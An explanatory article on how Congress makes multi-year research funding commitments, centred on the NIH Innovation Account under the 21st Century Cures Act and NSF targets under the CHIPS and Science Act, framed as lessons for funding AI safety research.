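# Multi-year research funding commitments in the United States, from the 21st Century Cures Act to the CHIPS and Science Act, and their lessons for AI safety research

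## How Congress promises research money and how it pays

A multi-year research funding commitment is a promise by the United States Congress to give a research agency money for several years. Scientific projects run for years, but Congress sets most research budgets one year at a time, and it has tried different ways to address the mismatch. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 set up a ten-year account for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency. Payments from the account did not count against the spending limits then in force, and Congress appropriated the full scheduled amount through fiscal year 2025. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 instead set target budgets for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports research outside medicine, and by 2026 NSF was receiving about half its target. Anyone who wants Congress to fund a decade of AI safety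 research, which aims to make artificial intelligence systems reliable and keep them under human control, would have to choose among the same methods.

Each law relied on a commitment device, a legal or budgetary arrangement meant to make a later Congress more likely to pay what an earlier one promised. How well such a device works depends largely on which stage of the budget process it affects.

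### From authorization to payment

The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law", and it lets Congress decide how to make those laws. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, traces the present two-step procedure to House and Senate rules. The House adopted its rule in 1837, after policy disputes had delayed spending bills, and the Senate followed in 1850.

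An authorization is a law that creates an agency or programme and defines what it may do. Many such laws include an authorization of appropriations, which sets how much Congress may later provide for the purpose. Under House and Senate rules, this figure came to serve as a maximum for later appropriations, but no rule requires Congress to provide that much. The money comes only with an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit the government to spend a stated sum, usually within a stated period. Different committees write the two kinds of law, so the members who promise money are mostly not the ones who have to find it.

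The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $17.8 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2026 (October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026), according to *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The President asked for $3.9 billion. In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill with $9.0 billion, and in September its House counterpart approved one with $7.0 billion. Even the Senate bill left out almost half the authorized amount, which Congress can do without repealing the authorization.

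After Congress appropriates money, NSF still has to choose a project and sign a grant award before anyone is paid. Signing the award creates an obligation, a binding commitment to pay, and payments from the Treasury follow. Until the award is signed, Congress can also cancel the money by passing a law called a rescission, or the executive branch can withhold or delay it by action or inaction, which is called impoundment.

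In fiscal year 2025, NSF lost $234 million for large research facilities that Congress had designated as emergency funding. The designation effectively exempted the money from that year's spending limits, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Fiscal Responsibility Act (FRA) in FY2025* (2025), but it also gave the President a say over whether NSF could spend it. In March 2025 President Trump declared that the need was not an emergency and cancelled the funding.

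### Annual votes, stopgaps and money that needs neither

That dollar was discretionary funding, which Congress decides on each year in appropriations acts. Mandatory funding is provided by other laws and continues without a yearly vote until the law expires or Congress changes it. *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy* (Doran, 2018) notes that Social Security, a mandatory programme, paid out $911.4 billion in 2016 under laws Congress had passed many years before. NSF depends almost entirely on the annual vote. In fiscal year 2024 it had about $9.1 billion of discretionary money and $204 million of mandatory money, which came from visa fees, donations and a workforce programme in the CHIPS and Science Act.

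Congress can also make an ordinary appropriation available beyond the current fiscal year. In an advance appropriation, Congress approves money now that becomes available in a later fiscal year. No-year money stays available until the agency has spent it.

The annual vote is usually late. By Doran's count, Congress had passed all its regular appropriations bills before the start of the fiscal year only four times since fiscal year 1977. When it misses that deadline, parts of the government shut down unless it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded, usually at the previous year's level. Congress passed 175 of these for fiscal years 1977 to 2016, which together covered 8,064 days, or more than 22 years. Continuing resolutions generally forbid agencies to start new programmes.

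Stopgaps do particular harm to a promise of rising budgets, because each one repeats an old funding level when the schedule calls for a higher one. NSF's funding stayed at its 2024 level for all of fiscal year 2025. Congress finished the 2026 bills only in April 2026, more than six months into the fiscal year, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Appropriations 101* (2026). For fiscal year 2027, Congress cleared a stopgap on September 1, ahead of the deadline and before it had passed any of the twelve regular bills, as Marcia Smith reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). That stopgap was to run until December 11.

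### Spending caps and subcommittee allocations

In some years, appropriators must also work within spending caps, which are statutory limits on total discretionary funding in a fiscal year. The Budget Control Act of 2011 imposed caps for fiscal years 2012 to 2021, with one for defence and another for everything else, including civilian research (Lynch and Driessen, 2022, *Expiration of the Discretionary Spending Limits*). Exceeding a cap would trigger automatic across-the-board cuts, called sequestration. Fiscal years 2022 and 2023 had no caps, but the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 brought them back for 2024 and 2025. There are none for 2026 (Congressional Budget Office, 2026), and the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget finds no enforceable ones for 2027, although the 2023 act sets a non-binding target of holding growth to 1 percent a year through 2029.

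Even while caps were law, Congress kept moving them. In January 2012, after a special committee failed to agree on a plan to reduce the deficit, an automatic mechanism lowered the caps for the years ahead. Four budget deals and a tax law then raised them. Lynch and Driessen give the successive figures for nondefence spending, here in billions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Cap set in August 2011 | After the automatic reduction | Final cap |
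|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 510 | 472 | 492 |
| 2016 | 530 | 493 | 518 |
| 2018 | 553 | 517 | 579 |
| 2020 | 578 | 545 | 622 |
| 2021 | 590 | 557 | 627 |

From 2018 on, the final cap was higher than the one Congress had first written in 2011.

In years without caps, the limits come from Congress's own procedure. The House and Senate are supposed to agree each year on a budget resolution, which is not a law and does not go to the President. It gives each chamber's Appropriations Committee a total, called the 302(a) allocation. The committee divides that total into subcommittee allocations, or 302(b) allocations, one for each of its twelve subcommittees. If a bill exceeds its subcommittee's allocation, any member can raise a point of order, an objection that blocks the bill unless the chamber waives it. The House can usually waive it by a simple majority, while the Senate needs three-fifths.

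Congress often adopts no budget resolution, and a chamber then sets the spending total for itself by passing a "deeming resolution." The House did this in June 2022, setting $1.6 trillion for fiscal year 2023. Sometimes appropriators use informal interim figures instead, which are unenforceable under the Budget Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforceable Spending Allocations in the Congressional Budget Process*.

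The subcommittee's allocation forces research programmes to compete with other spending. NSF shares a bill with the Commerce and Justice departments and with NASA, whose budget alone was $24.4 billion in fiscal year 2026. Unless the subcommittee's total grows, an extra $1 billion for NSF has to come from other departments or agencies in that bill. An authorization of appropriations does not affect the subcommittee's total.

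### Why one Congress cannot bind the next

Congress could not have solved NSF's problem in 2022 by forbidding later Congresses to pay less. American courts hold that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors", a principle the Supreme Court discussed at length in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), the Court refused to hold Ohio to a statute that "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat. Under a related rule, when two statutes contradict each other, the later one governs.

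In *Winstar*, the Supreme Court held that the government had breached its contracts with several financial institutions. A researcher with a signed award therefore has a stronger legal claim to funding than an agency with only an authorization, though how strong depends on the terms of the award.

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argued that the principle has no good foundation and that legislatures should be free to bind their successors, within the Constitution's other limits. Their example is a statute that bans bicycles in the park and includes a clause allowing only a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A later simple majority might try to repeal the clause first and then the ban, so the clause must also require a two-thirds majority for its own repeal.

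They argue that such laws can be useful. Lenders may charge a government less interest if later governments cannot easily repudiate the debt. Legislators who all want to close military bases, but who each expect to give way when voters complain, may be better off binding themselves in advance. One of their examples is close to research funding. In it, a Congress that wants to convince adversaries it will build up its forces passes a large military budget and forbids any later cut without a two-thirds vote.

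Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, replied that the Constitution lets each chamber set its own procedural rules, and that every Congress must hold this power in full. They also thought entrenchment was dangerous, because a temporary radical majority could lock in its preferences and later lawmakers could not respond to changed conditions.

Doran finds both sides' constitutional arguments unconvincing. The clause on proceedings does not settle whether an earlier Congress can bind a later one. Allowing it limits the later Congress's power, but forbidding it limits the earlier one's, so an argument that assumes the later Congress must prevail is circular. Doran also rejects Posner and Vermeule's argument that the general grant of legislative power includes a power to entrench, because the Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and entrenchment is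 not on it.

Doran argues that Congress alone decides what counts as a validly enacted law, so a later Congress could override an entrenching statute by declaring its own new law valid. Strict binding, which he calls hard entrenchment, would have no effect even if the Constitution permitted it. Posner and Vermeule leave open whether courts should enforce entrenched statutes, and without court enforcement the guarantee would depend on the later Congress choosing to honor it. The constitutional dispute therefore matters little for a research budget.

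### Political binding

Congress can still use soft entrenchment, Doran's term for anything a legislature does that makes change harder for a later majority without forbidding it. Some soft entrenchment is deliberate, and later Congresses have not always respected it. In 1871 Congress declared an end to treaties with Native American tribes, and every later Congress has honoured that. In the 1990s, three Congresses followed a base-closing procedure set by an earlier one, under which a commission's list took effect unless Congress voted it down within 45 days. Deficit limits have the worst record. Congress repeatedly set aside those of 1985 and 1990, and Doran thought it unrealistic from the start to expect Congress to obey the 2011 caps.

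Doran puts more weight on unintended entrenchment. A bill has to get past committee chairs, committees, party leaders, floor votes in both chambers and usually a Senate filibuster, which takes 60 votes to end. Each of these can stop a change, so existing policy tends to survive. If Congress does nothing, mandatory funding is still paid on schedule, and opponents have to get a bill past all these obstacles to stop it. Supporters of a discretionary target have to get a bill past the same obstacles to fund it.

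Federal trust funds are accounts that draw mostly on earmarked taxes and that the law restricts to set purposes. In *Conclusions*, the last chapter of *Putting Trust in the US Budget*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik (2000) argues that the deliberate commitments in these funds have value even though Congress can repeal any law, and that inherited commitments still leave today's politicians meaningful choices. Trust funds compelled politicians to keep long-term promises, although they did not set aside the real economic resources to pay for them. Claimants could say that the money was theirs by right, and a later Congress that wanted to cut had to argue on those terms. Patashnik concludes that such devices work best when they use the incentives officeholders already have, and less well when they try to override them.

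This binds the later Congress politically, because it keeps its full legal power to stop but finds the political consequences too severe. The lesson applies only partly to research. Patashnik's main cases are Social Security, Medicare, highways, airports and the Superfund programme for toxic waste. Retired workers who paid a payroll tax for decades are numerous and know what they are owed, whereas few voters could name a research grant that a budget cut prevented. Because a research account has less political support, it probably needs stronger legal protection.

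### Four tests of a commitment device

Four questions bring out the differences between one promise of research money and another.

1. Must a later Congress act to pay, or act to stop paying? An authorization of appropriations is weak here, since it yields nothing until Congress votes again. Mandatory funding and advance appropriations are stronger. They are not immune: under reconciliation, a budget procedure that escapes the filibuster, the Senate can change mandatory programmes by simple majority, and Smith counts two reconciliation bills passed in the present Congress alone.

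2. Does the money compete with other programmes? Discretionary money under a subcommittee allocation does, every year. Drafters can avoid this by making the money mandatory or by exempting it from the cap and the allocation, as they did in the Cures Act. An exemption from caps alone is worth less in a year that has none.

3. Is base funding protected? Base funding is a programme's ordinary annual appropriation, apart from any dedicated account. Suppose a programme has a base of $100 million and a new account adds $50 million. If appropriators respond by cutting the base to $70 million, the programme gains only $20 million. The missing $30 million is displacement, and the dedicated account will still show that Congress paid in full.

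4. Can the executive withhold it? A promise may survive every vote in Congress and fail afterwards, through impoundment or through a condition that gives the President a decision of his own. Congress had already appropriated the $234 million for NSF's facilities in March 2025, and NSF still could not spend it.

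## How the NIH Innovation Account worked

In July 2015 the House of Representatives voted 344 to 77 for a version of the 21st Century Cures Act that would have given NIH $8.75 billion over five years without further votes. The version that became law in December 2016 authorized $4.796 billion over ten years. This money was exempt from federal spending limits, but Congress had to vote each year to release it.

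### The bargain

The 2015 bill, printed in the Congressional Record's *21st Century Cures Act* (2015), created an "NIH and Cures Innovation Fund" and provided that $1.86 billion a year was "authorized to be appropriated, and appropriated" to it. The words "and appropriated" made the money mandatory, whereas an ordinary authorization leaves funding to a later appropriations act. NIH's share was $1.75 billion a year for fiscal years 2016 to 2020, and the rest was for developing drugs and medical devices. To prevent displacement, the bill also required that the money "supplement, not supplant" the health department's other funding.

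NIH already received about $150 million a year in mandatory funding for type 1 diabetes research (Ambrose, 2016, *NIH Could Receive Multi-Billion Dollar Boost in 'Cures' Legislation*). The new fund would have been more than ten times as large and would have added about 5 percent to NIH's annual budget of $32.3 billion.

Fiscal conservatives objected mainly to making the funding mandatory. According to Heritage Action's *KEY VOTE* (2016), the conservative lobbying group had opposed the 2015 bill, which never reached a vote in the Senate, because it created new mandatory spending when the government was already $19 trillion in debt. In November 2016, Senate Democrats such as Elizabeth Warren and Patty Murray wanted the funding to be mandatory and Republicans were still resisting, according to National Journal's *Medical research funding* (2016).

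The final text required Congress to approve the money each year, as conservatives had wanted, and cut the average payment to NIH from $1,750 million a year to $480 million. Senator Lamar Alexander, the Republican who led the bill in the Senate, defended the result in *21st Century Cures Bill* (2016). He said the law added no mandatory spending, offset its spending with cuts elsewhere, and kept the yearly approval, which he thought was how the process should work. He also noted that Congress had raised NIH's ordinary budget by $2 billion the year before, and that the appropriations committees had just approved another $2 billion. If both increases lasted ten years, they would be worth $40 billion, compared with about $5 billion from the Cures Act.

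Several Democrats doubted that the money would come. Representative Lloyd Doggett had voted for the 2015 bill but withdrew his support from the new one, calling its funding "maybe money", as Ambrose (2016) reported in *House Passes Sweeping Biomedical Innovation Bill with $4.8 Billion Boost for NIH*. Warren (2016), in *21st Century Cures Bill*, called the funding a "fig leaf" and said most of it would not exist unless future Congresses passed more bills. DeLauro (2016), in *DeLauro Speaks on the House Floor*, said there was no guarantee that appropriators would follow through. In *Pallone Floor Statement on 21st Century Cures Act* (2016), even Frank Pallone, the lead Democratic negotiator in the House, regretted the lack of guaranteed funding, though he voted for the bill.

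Other lawmakers feared that appropriators would use the account in place of increases to NIH's base budget, according to *21st Century Cures Act Sails Through Senate, President Will Sign Soon* (Ambrose, 2016). Section 1001 of the final law, which created the account, has no "supplement, not supplant" clause to address this concern. Another section set target totals for NIH as a whole, starting at $34.9 billion for fiscal year 2018, but these were authorizations of appropriations and provided no money.

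The doubters got a letter from Speaker Paul Ryan. According to the transcript *Pelosi Remarks at the Congressional Enrollment Ceremony* (2016), the House Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi announced on December 8, 2016, that Ryan had promised in writing that Congress would "robustly fund these commitments in the years ahead", and not only in 2017. The letter had no legal force and could not bind a later Speaker.

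The first appropriation was better evidence of Congress's intent. In the same week, Congress passed a stopgap law that mostly repeated the previous year's funding levels but gave the new account the full $352 million due in fiscal year 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The House passed the stopgap on December 8, one day after the Senate approved the Cures Act.

### Section 1001, step by step

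The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Cures Act* (2023), a compilation of the law as amended, sets out the mechanism in about a page and a half. The scheduled sum peaked at $1,085 million in fiscal year 2023.

The law lists an amount for each fiscal year from 2017 to 2026 and directs the Treasury to transfer it from the general fund into the account. These transfers needed no new vote. If the law had also let NIH spend the balance without any further step, the $1,085 million would have been mandatory funding like that in the 2015 bill.

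The law made the transferred money "unavailable" until Congress appropriated it, so NIH could not make any awards from the $1,085 million when it arrived. In practice, the transfer only set how much Congress could later exempt from its spending limits.

Congress then had to appropriate the money in an annual spending law, under the heading "NIH Innovation Account", and for 2023 it appropriated the full amount. The funding was legally discretionary, so the NIH would have received none of it if Congress had not acted.

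Budget officials estimate how much discretionary money a spending bill provides, and the estimate determines whether the bill breaks a limit. Section 1001 exempted the account's appropriation by requiring officials to subtract it from any such estimate under the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the basis for subcommittee allocations, and the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, which contains the statutory caps. For 2023 they subtracted $1,085 million, and the locked balance in the account fell by the same amount.

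The amount exempt from the ordinary spending limits could not exceed the balance in the account. If appropriators had put $1,200 million under the account's heading in 2023, $115 million of it would have counted against those limits, assuming nothing was left over from earlier years. The wording refers to the whole remaining balance, so a Congress that skipped a payment could probably have made it up later without losing the exemption, although the yearly ceilings for each project would have complicated that.

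Those ceilings were strict. NIH could spend the money on only four projects:

- the Precision Medicine Initiative, which studies how treatment should vary with a patient's genes and circumstances ($419 million in 2023);
- the BRAIN Initiative, which develops tools for studying the brain ($450 million);
- cancer research, the "Cancer Moonshot" that Vice President Biden had championed ($216 million);
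- clinical research with adult stem cells, for which recipients had to match each federal dollar (nothing in 2023, because its funding ended in 2020).

NIH could not move the money to anything else, even under transfer powers that Congress had granted in other laws.

The money was also "no-year" funding, which remains available until it is spent. A budget office schedule reproduced in OpenOMB's *NIH Innovation, CURES Act* shows that about $47.0 million of it was carried into a new fiscal year.

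The law required NIH to report to Congress by October 1 of each fiscal year through 2027. The last report was therefore due on October 1, 2026, the first day of fiscal year 2027, but the whole section, including the reporting requirement, expired on September 30, 2026.

Section 1004 also provided that a bill cancelling or reducing the account's balance would not count as a cut in mandatory spending. Congress often pays for new programmes by cutting old ones, and a locked balance of several hundred million dollars would have been a tempting target. The rule made the account nearly useless for that purpose. A later Congress could have overridden it, but only openly.

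### The same sum in an ordinary budget line

Suppose the subcommittee responsible for NIH has already assigned all of its $200 billion allocation. If it adds $1.085 billion to an ordinary NIH budget line, the bill provides $201.085 billion and exceeds the allocation, so the subcommittee has to cut other programmes by $1.085 billion. If it appropriates the same sum through the account, the bill still provides $201.085 billion, but the official estimate is $200 billion, so the subcommittee does not have to cut other programmes.

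| | NIH Innovation Account | Ordinary NIH budget line |
|---|---|---|
| Does Congress have to vote for the money? | Yes, each year | Yes, each year |
| How much of the $1,085 million counts against the limits? | None | All of it |
| What can NIH spend it on? | Three projects in 2023, each with a ceiling | Whatever the appropriation allows |
| How long does it last? | Until spent | Usually a stated period |
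| What happens the next year? | The exempt sum falls to $407 million | A stopgap would repeat the same level |

The ordinary line does better in the last row. An increase in base funding tends to carry over because appropriators start from the previous year's level, whereas the account followed its own schedule of increases and decreases. When Congress extended 2024 funding levels through all of fiscal year 2025, it had to write an exception that cut the account by $280 million, to the scheduled $127 million (Congressional Research Service, 2026). If Congress had repeated the 2024 level, the amount above the account's balance would not have been exempt.

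The account was also small compared with the rest of NIH, even at its peak. The agency's total for fiscal year 2023 was $49.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023), including $1.5 billion for a new health research agency housed within it. This total was $3 billion more than the year before. The account grew from $496 million to $1,085 million, supplying about a fifth of the increase, and the rest had to compete with other spending for funding in the usual way.

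### The savings that paid for it

The conservatives wanted savings elsewhere to pay for the money exempted from the limit, so the law cut mandatory programmes and sold oil. The Congressional Budget Office's *Direct Spending And Revenue Effects For H.R. 34* (2016) gives the official figure for each saving both as budget authority, which is the legal permission to commit money, and as outlays, which are the money the Treasury pays out. The table shows ten-year savings in millions of dollars.

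| Source of savings | Budget authority | Outlays |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and Public Health Fund | 3,500 | 3,461 |
| Sales from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| Lower Medicare payments for infusion drugs | 660 | 660 |
| Affordable Care Act money for US territories | 464 | 0 |
| Medicare home infusion therapy | 372 | 372 |
| Medicaid payments for medical equipment | 370 | 370 |
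| Other provisions, net cost | −133 | −133 |
| Total | 6,273 | 5,770 |

These savings went toward $6,296 million in transfers to three new accounts: $4,796 million for NIH, $500 million for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and $1,000 million for state responses to opioid abuse. With $32 million of new revenue, the savings in budget authority just covered the transfers, but the savings in outlays fell about half a billion dollars short. Most of the gap came from the territories' money. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget notes in *Cures Bill Has Been Released* that cancelling this money saved no cash because the government was unlikely ever to spend it.

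The Congressional Budget Office's figures also explain the account's irregular schedule. In each of the ten years, the savings exceed the transfers to the three accounts by exactly $1 million, so negotiators must have set one to match the other. In 2023, for example, the savings were $1,136 million and the transfers $1,135 million, and in 2025 they were $183 million and $182 million. The cuts to the Prevention Fund are round numbers, such as $500 million and $1,000 million, and so are the sums for opioids and the FDA. The NIH sums are less round, such as $1,085 million and $407 million, which suggests that NIH received what was left over each year.

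The account's funding peaked in 2023 because the law cut the Prevention Fund by $1 billion that year, twice as much as the year before. In 2024 the cut fell to $300 million. The funding schedule followed the available savings, and there is no sign that it followed what a brain-imaging project or a large patient study would need each year.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 had set up the Prevention Fund as a lasting source of money for public health work, but DeLauro complained that Congress had already used it to fill gaps in ordinary appropriations. The Cures Act's use of the fund shows why section 1004 mattered. Congress could count a cut to the Prevention Fund as a saving to pay for something else, and section 1004 ruled this out for the NIH account.

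Heritage Action called these savings gimmicks. The same Congress had voted a year earlier to repeal the Affordable Care Act and cancel the whole Prevention Fund, so the group argued that Congress should not have counted the fund's money as available for new spending. It also argued that any proceeds from selling emergency oil should go towards reducing debt. The first objection is about consistency and does not make the estimate wrong, because the repeal had not become law, the fund was still due to receive the money, and cutting it did reduce future spending.

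Representative Michael Burgess, a supporter of the bill, told the House that it would fully offset its new funding and also reduce the deficit by almost $6 billion, according to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of Senate Amendment to H.R. 34* (2016). The Congressional Budget Office did estimate a $5.8 billion reduction, but it left out all spending that would need a later appropriation, including the research, FDA and opioid money that the savings were supposed to pay for. After Congress appropriated that money, little or nothing would remain of the reduction. The law did prevent another kind of double counting by keeping the savings off the official pay-as-you-go record, where lawmakers could have used them to offset another bill.

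The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB) warned that most of the offsets were also temporary, so there would be nothing to pay for continued spending after the tenth year. Researchers would face a "cliff" when the account ended, and to renew it, Congress would have to find new savings or new room under its spending limits.

### What the exemption was worth

The exemption mattered most when a cap was tight, most clearly in fiscal year 2017. Congress had used every dollar allowed under that year's adjusted nondefence cap of $553.6 billion, according to *CBO*, ExecutiveGov's news summary of the Congressional Budget Office's findings. The $352 million for NIH was on top of that, because the office's *Final Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 2017* (2017) left it out of the calculation. Without the exemption, Congress would have had to cut $352 million elsewhere, use another exception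 or raise the cap.

In other capped years the benefit is harder to establish. The 2018 deal raised that year's nondefence cap by more than $60 billion, over a hundred times the account's $496 million for the year. With that much room, appropriators could probably have funded cancer and brain research without any special rule, though they would still have had to choose it over other uses.

The drafters could not have known how long caps would last. In 2016, the caps in law ran only to 2021, but the Cures Act scheduled $2,341 million of NIH's $4,796 million, almost half, for later years. Caps ended up applying in seven of the ten years, and those seven years account for $2,989 million of the scheduled money, or 62 percent. The other $1,807 million, including the largest annual payment, fell in 2022, 2023 and 2026, when there were no caps to be exempt from.

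When spending caps returned for 2024, the exemption in section 1001 applied to them without an amendment. The section refers to any estimate under the 1985 act, and Congress placed the new caps in that act. The Congressional Budget Office (2024) again excluded the money from its calculations. An exemption tied to the 2011 caps would have expired with them in 2021.

The reference to the 1974 act had a similar effect in years without statutory caps, because subcommittee allocations still limited each spending bill and the account's money did not count against them. The benefit was less secure than under a statutory cap, for two reasons. First, congressional leaders set the overall total themselves and could have raised it slightly to fit the research money. For fiscal year 2023, the House's total was $1.6 trillion, and the account's $1,085 million was less than 0.1 percent of that. Second,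 when appropriators work from informal interim figures that no member can enforce, an exemption from those figures has little legal value.

For the subcommittee, the choice looked much the same with or without a cap. Its members could not raise the overall total on their own. Appropriating the $1,085 million took nothing from other programmes in their bill, and refusing it freed nothing to spend elsewhere, because the exemption applied only to money under that one heading. This is probably the best explanation of why the yearly vote, which worried many Democrats, was a smaller risk than it appeared. In 2016, before Congress had made any of the payments, the CRFB called the design "nearly guaranteed" spending.

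Heritage Action objected that the account was mandatory spending under another name and warned that it would set a terrible precedent. The account did set a precedent, but so far a narrow one. The Congressional Research Service's *Exceptions to the Budget Control Act's Discretionary Spending Limits* called the exemption unique, but a coronavirus relief law later gave similar treatment to some Army Corps of Engineers money. The Congressional Budget Office's *Final Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 2025* lists that money directly after the Cures Act.

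The exemption did not prevent the account's money from replacing base funding. NIH also paid for cancer and brain research from its base budget, and section 1001 did not stop appropriators from cutting that budget while releasing the full $216 million for cancer in 2023.

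## What the account paid and what happened to its programmes

Congress appropriated all $4,796 million on the NIH Innovation Account's ten-year schedule, but this did not guarantee stable budgets for the programmes it funded. The BRAIN Initiative's funding fell from $620 million in 2022 to $321 million in 2025, largely because Congress halved the initiative's base funding in the year of its largest payment from the account.

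### The schedule as paid

Sekar (2025), in *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*, lists what the Cures Act scheduled for each project, here in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Cancer Moonshot | BRAIN | Precision medicine | Adult stem cells | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 300 | 10 | 40 | 2 | 352 |
| 2018 | 300 | 86 | 100 | 10 | 496 |
| 2019 | 400 | 115 | 186 | 10 | 711 |
| 2020 | 195 | 140 | 149 | 8 | 492 |
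| 2021 | 195 | 100 | 109 | – | 404 |
| 2022 | 194 | 152 | 150 | – | 496 |
| 2023 | 216 | 450 | 419 | – | 1,085 |
| 2024 | – | 172 | 235 | – | 407 |
| 2025 | – | 91 | 36 | – | 127 |
| 2026 | – | 195 | 31 | – | 226 |
| Total | 1,800 | 1,511 | 1,455 | 30 | 4,796 |

The account's annual total doubled to $711 million by 2019, fell to $404 million in 2021 and rose to $1,085 million in 2023. By 2025 it was 88 percent below that peak. Cancer research received more than half of its $1.8 billion in the first three years and nothing after 2023. BRAIN and precision medicine each received nearly 30 percent of their ten-year funding in 2023.

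Sekar, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, finds that Congress appropriated the full amount every year from 2017 to 2025. Each party held the White House and a majority in each chamber at some point in those nine years. For 2026, the budget office schedule published by OpenOMB shows a $226 million appropriation and a plan to move $195 million of it to other NIH accounts. The $195 million is BRAIN's share, and the remaining $31 million matches the sum for precision medicine.

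The account received its last payment in a year for which President Trump had asked Congress to cut NIH by 40.6 percent, from $47.0 billion to $27.9 billion. His request still included the account's full $226 million, according to Sekar's figures. Few parts of NIH's budget had such protection from both the White House and Congress.

The schedule also capped the account's funding. When Congress extended 2024 funding levels through fiscal year 2025, most of NIH kept the same funding, but the account fell by $280 million to its scheduled level because the exemption from spending limits covered only that amount. Precision medicine lost $199 million and BRAIN lost $81 million.

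NIH's only other funding cut that year was a $77 million drop in mandatory money for diabetes research. The two programmes that Congress gave special treatment in 2016 lost funding in 2025 because of the same rules that had protected them.

### How Congress cut BRAIN's base

Congress funds BRAIN through the account and through base funding, which consists of lines in the budgets of ten NIH institutes and centres. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* gives figures for both through 2025. The 2026 figures come from *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), a message from the Society for Neuroscience (SfN) to its members. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

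| Fiscal year | From the account | Base funding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 152 | 468 | 620 |
| 2023 | 450 | 230 | 680 |
| 2024 | 172 | 230 | 402 |
| 2025 | 91 | 230 | 321 |
| 2026 | 195 | 234 | 429 |

In 2023 the account's payment to BRAIN rose by $298 million, but Congress cut the programme's base funding by $238 million, offsetting 80 percent of the increase. BRAIN's total funding still rose by $60 million, or almost 10 percent, so the cut would have been easy to overlook at the time.

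The budget rules gave appropriators a reason to do this. Only the base counted against their subcommittee's allocation, so by cutting it they could give BRAIN a sizeable increase and still have $238 million to spend on something else in the same bill.

A year later, in 2024, the account's payment to BRAIN fell by $278 million, as scheduled, and the same rules made the cut expensive to reverse. To keep BRAIN at $680 million, Congress would have had to add $278 million in base funding, all of it subject to the subcommittee's allocation, in the first year of the new spending caps. President Biden had requested $680 million, and a Senate report in July 2023 had recommended the same amount, according to *What neuroscientists should know*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. The final bill left the base at $230 million, and BRAIN's total fell by about 40 percent.

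Sekar calculates that the part of NIH's budget subject to the caps grew by $305 million in 2024. Restoring BRAIN's funding would have taken about nine-tenths of that increase. Congress instead directed an extra $100 million to research on Alzheimer's disease and related dementias and $75 million to mental health research, among other increases. In a year with looser spending limits, appropriators could have done all of these things, but in 2024 BRAIN's old base funding had to compete with other priorities as if it were money for a new programme.

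From 2023 to 2026, BRAIN lost more in base funding than it received from the account. The account paid it $908 million, but its base funding was $948 million less than it would have been if Congress had kept the base at its 2022 level of $468 million a year. BRAIN received $1,832 million in total over the four years, slightly less than the $1,872 million that the 2022 base alone would have provided. This comparison assumes that Congress would have kept the base at that level if the account had not existed, which seems a reasonable guess because NIH's ordinary funding as a whole did not shrink over the period.

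The account's payments did not displace base funding every time they rose. In 2026 the scheduled sum for BRAIN rose by $104 million, and Congress also raised the base by $4 million. By then the base was about half its former size and supporters were watching it closely, so Congress had less to cut and would have faced more political opposition for cutting it. The scheduled sum also rose much less in 2026 than in 2023.

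The "supplement, not supplant" clause in the House's 2015 bill would probably not have saved BRAIN's base, because it covered the health department's other funding in general. NIH's total rose by $3 billion in 2023, so appropriators could have argued that they were supplementing it. For the clause to have applied to the cut, it would have had to name BRAIN and set a minimum for its base. Even then, a later Congress could have overridden it in the appropriations act.

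### Who bore the cut

NIH usually commits to a research grant for several years and pays for it one year at a time. When a programme's budget falls, NIH funds existing grants first, so new applicants bear most of the loss. In 2024, for example, BRAIN kept paying its existing grants and in May cancelled or ended several calls for new proposals, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists reeling from past cuts advocate for more BRAIN Initiative funding*.

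Some of the researchers who lost out had already passed scientific review. Michael Dickinson, a bioengineer at the California Institute of Technology, applied for a BRAIN grant in June 2023 and received a high score that autumn. Expecting funding, he kept his staff and continued the experiments, and one member of the laboratory turned down another job. On April 26, 2024, almost seven months into the fiscal year, he learned that he was unlikely to get the grant. BRAIN emailed other applicants to say that it had deactivated their applications and advised them to seek funding elsewhere, including from NSF.

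BRAIN's director, John Ngai, told The Transmitter that NIH was looking for extra money from its neuroscience institutes but could not make up the $278 million. The institutes can move funds between programmes, because Congress mostly gives them a total and lets them decide how to divide it. But each institute had its own applicants waiting for funding, and the neurology and mental health institutes, which had split the account's BRAIN money equally, had just lost $139 million each.

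Weizhe Hong and Cory Miller, neuroscientists at two University of California campuses, argued in a November 2024 commentary that the cut came just as BRAIN's early investments were becoming useful. In its first years the programme had mostly paid for tools, such as maps of brain cells and viruses that can deliver genes to particular cell types. Other scientists could now use these tools to study behaviour and disease, but had less money to do so.

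### All of Us

The account's precision medicine money supported All of Us, an NIH research database that links volunteers' health records, genetic data, survey answers and biological samples. It has enrolled more than 888,000 people, and over 25,000 researchers use it, according to NIH's *Funding and Research Partnerships*. The account was more important to All of Us than to BRAIN, because base funding made up a much smaller share of All of Us's total.

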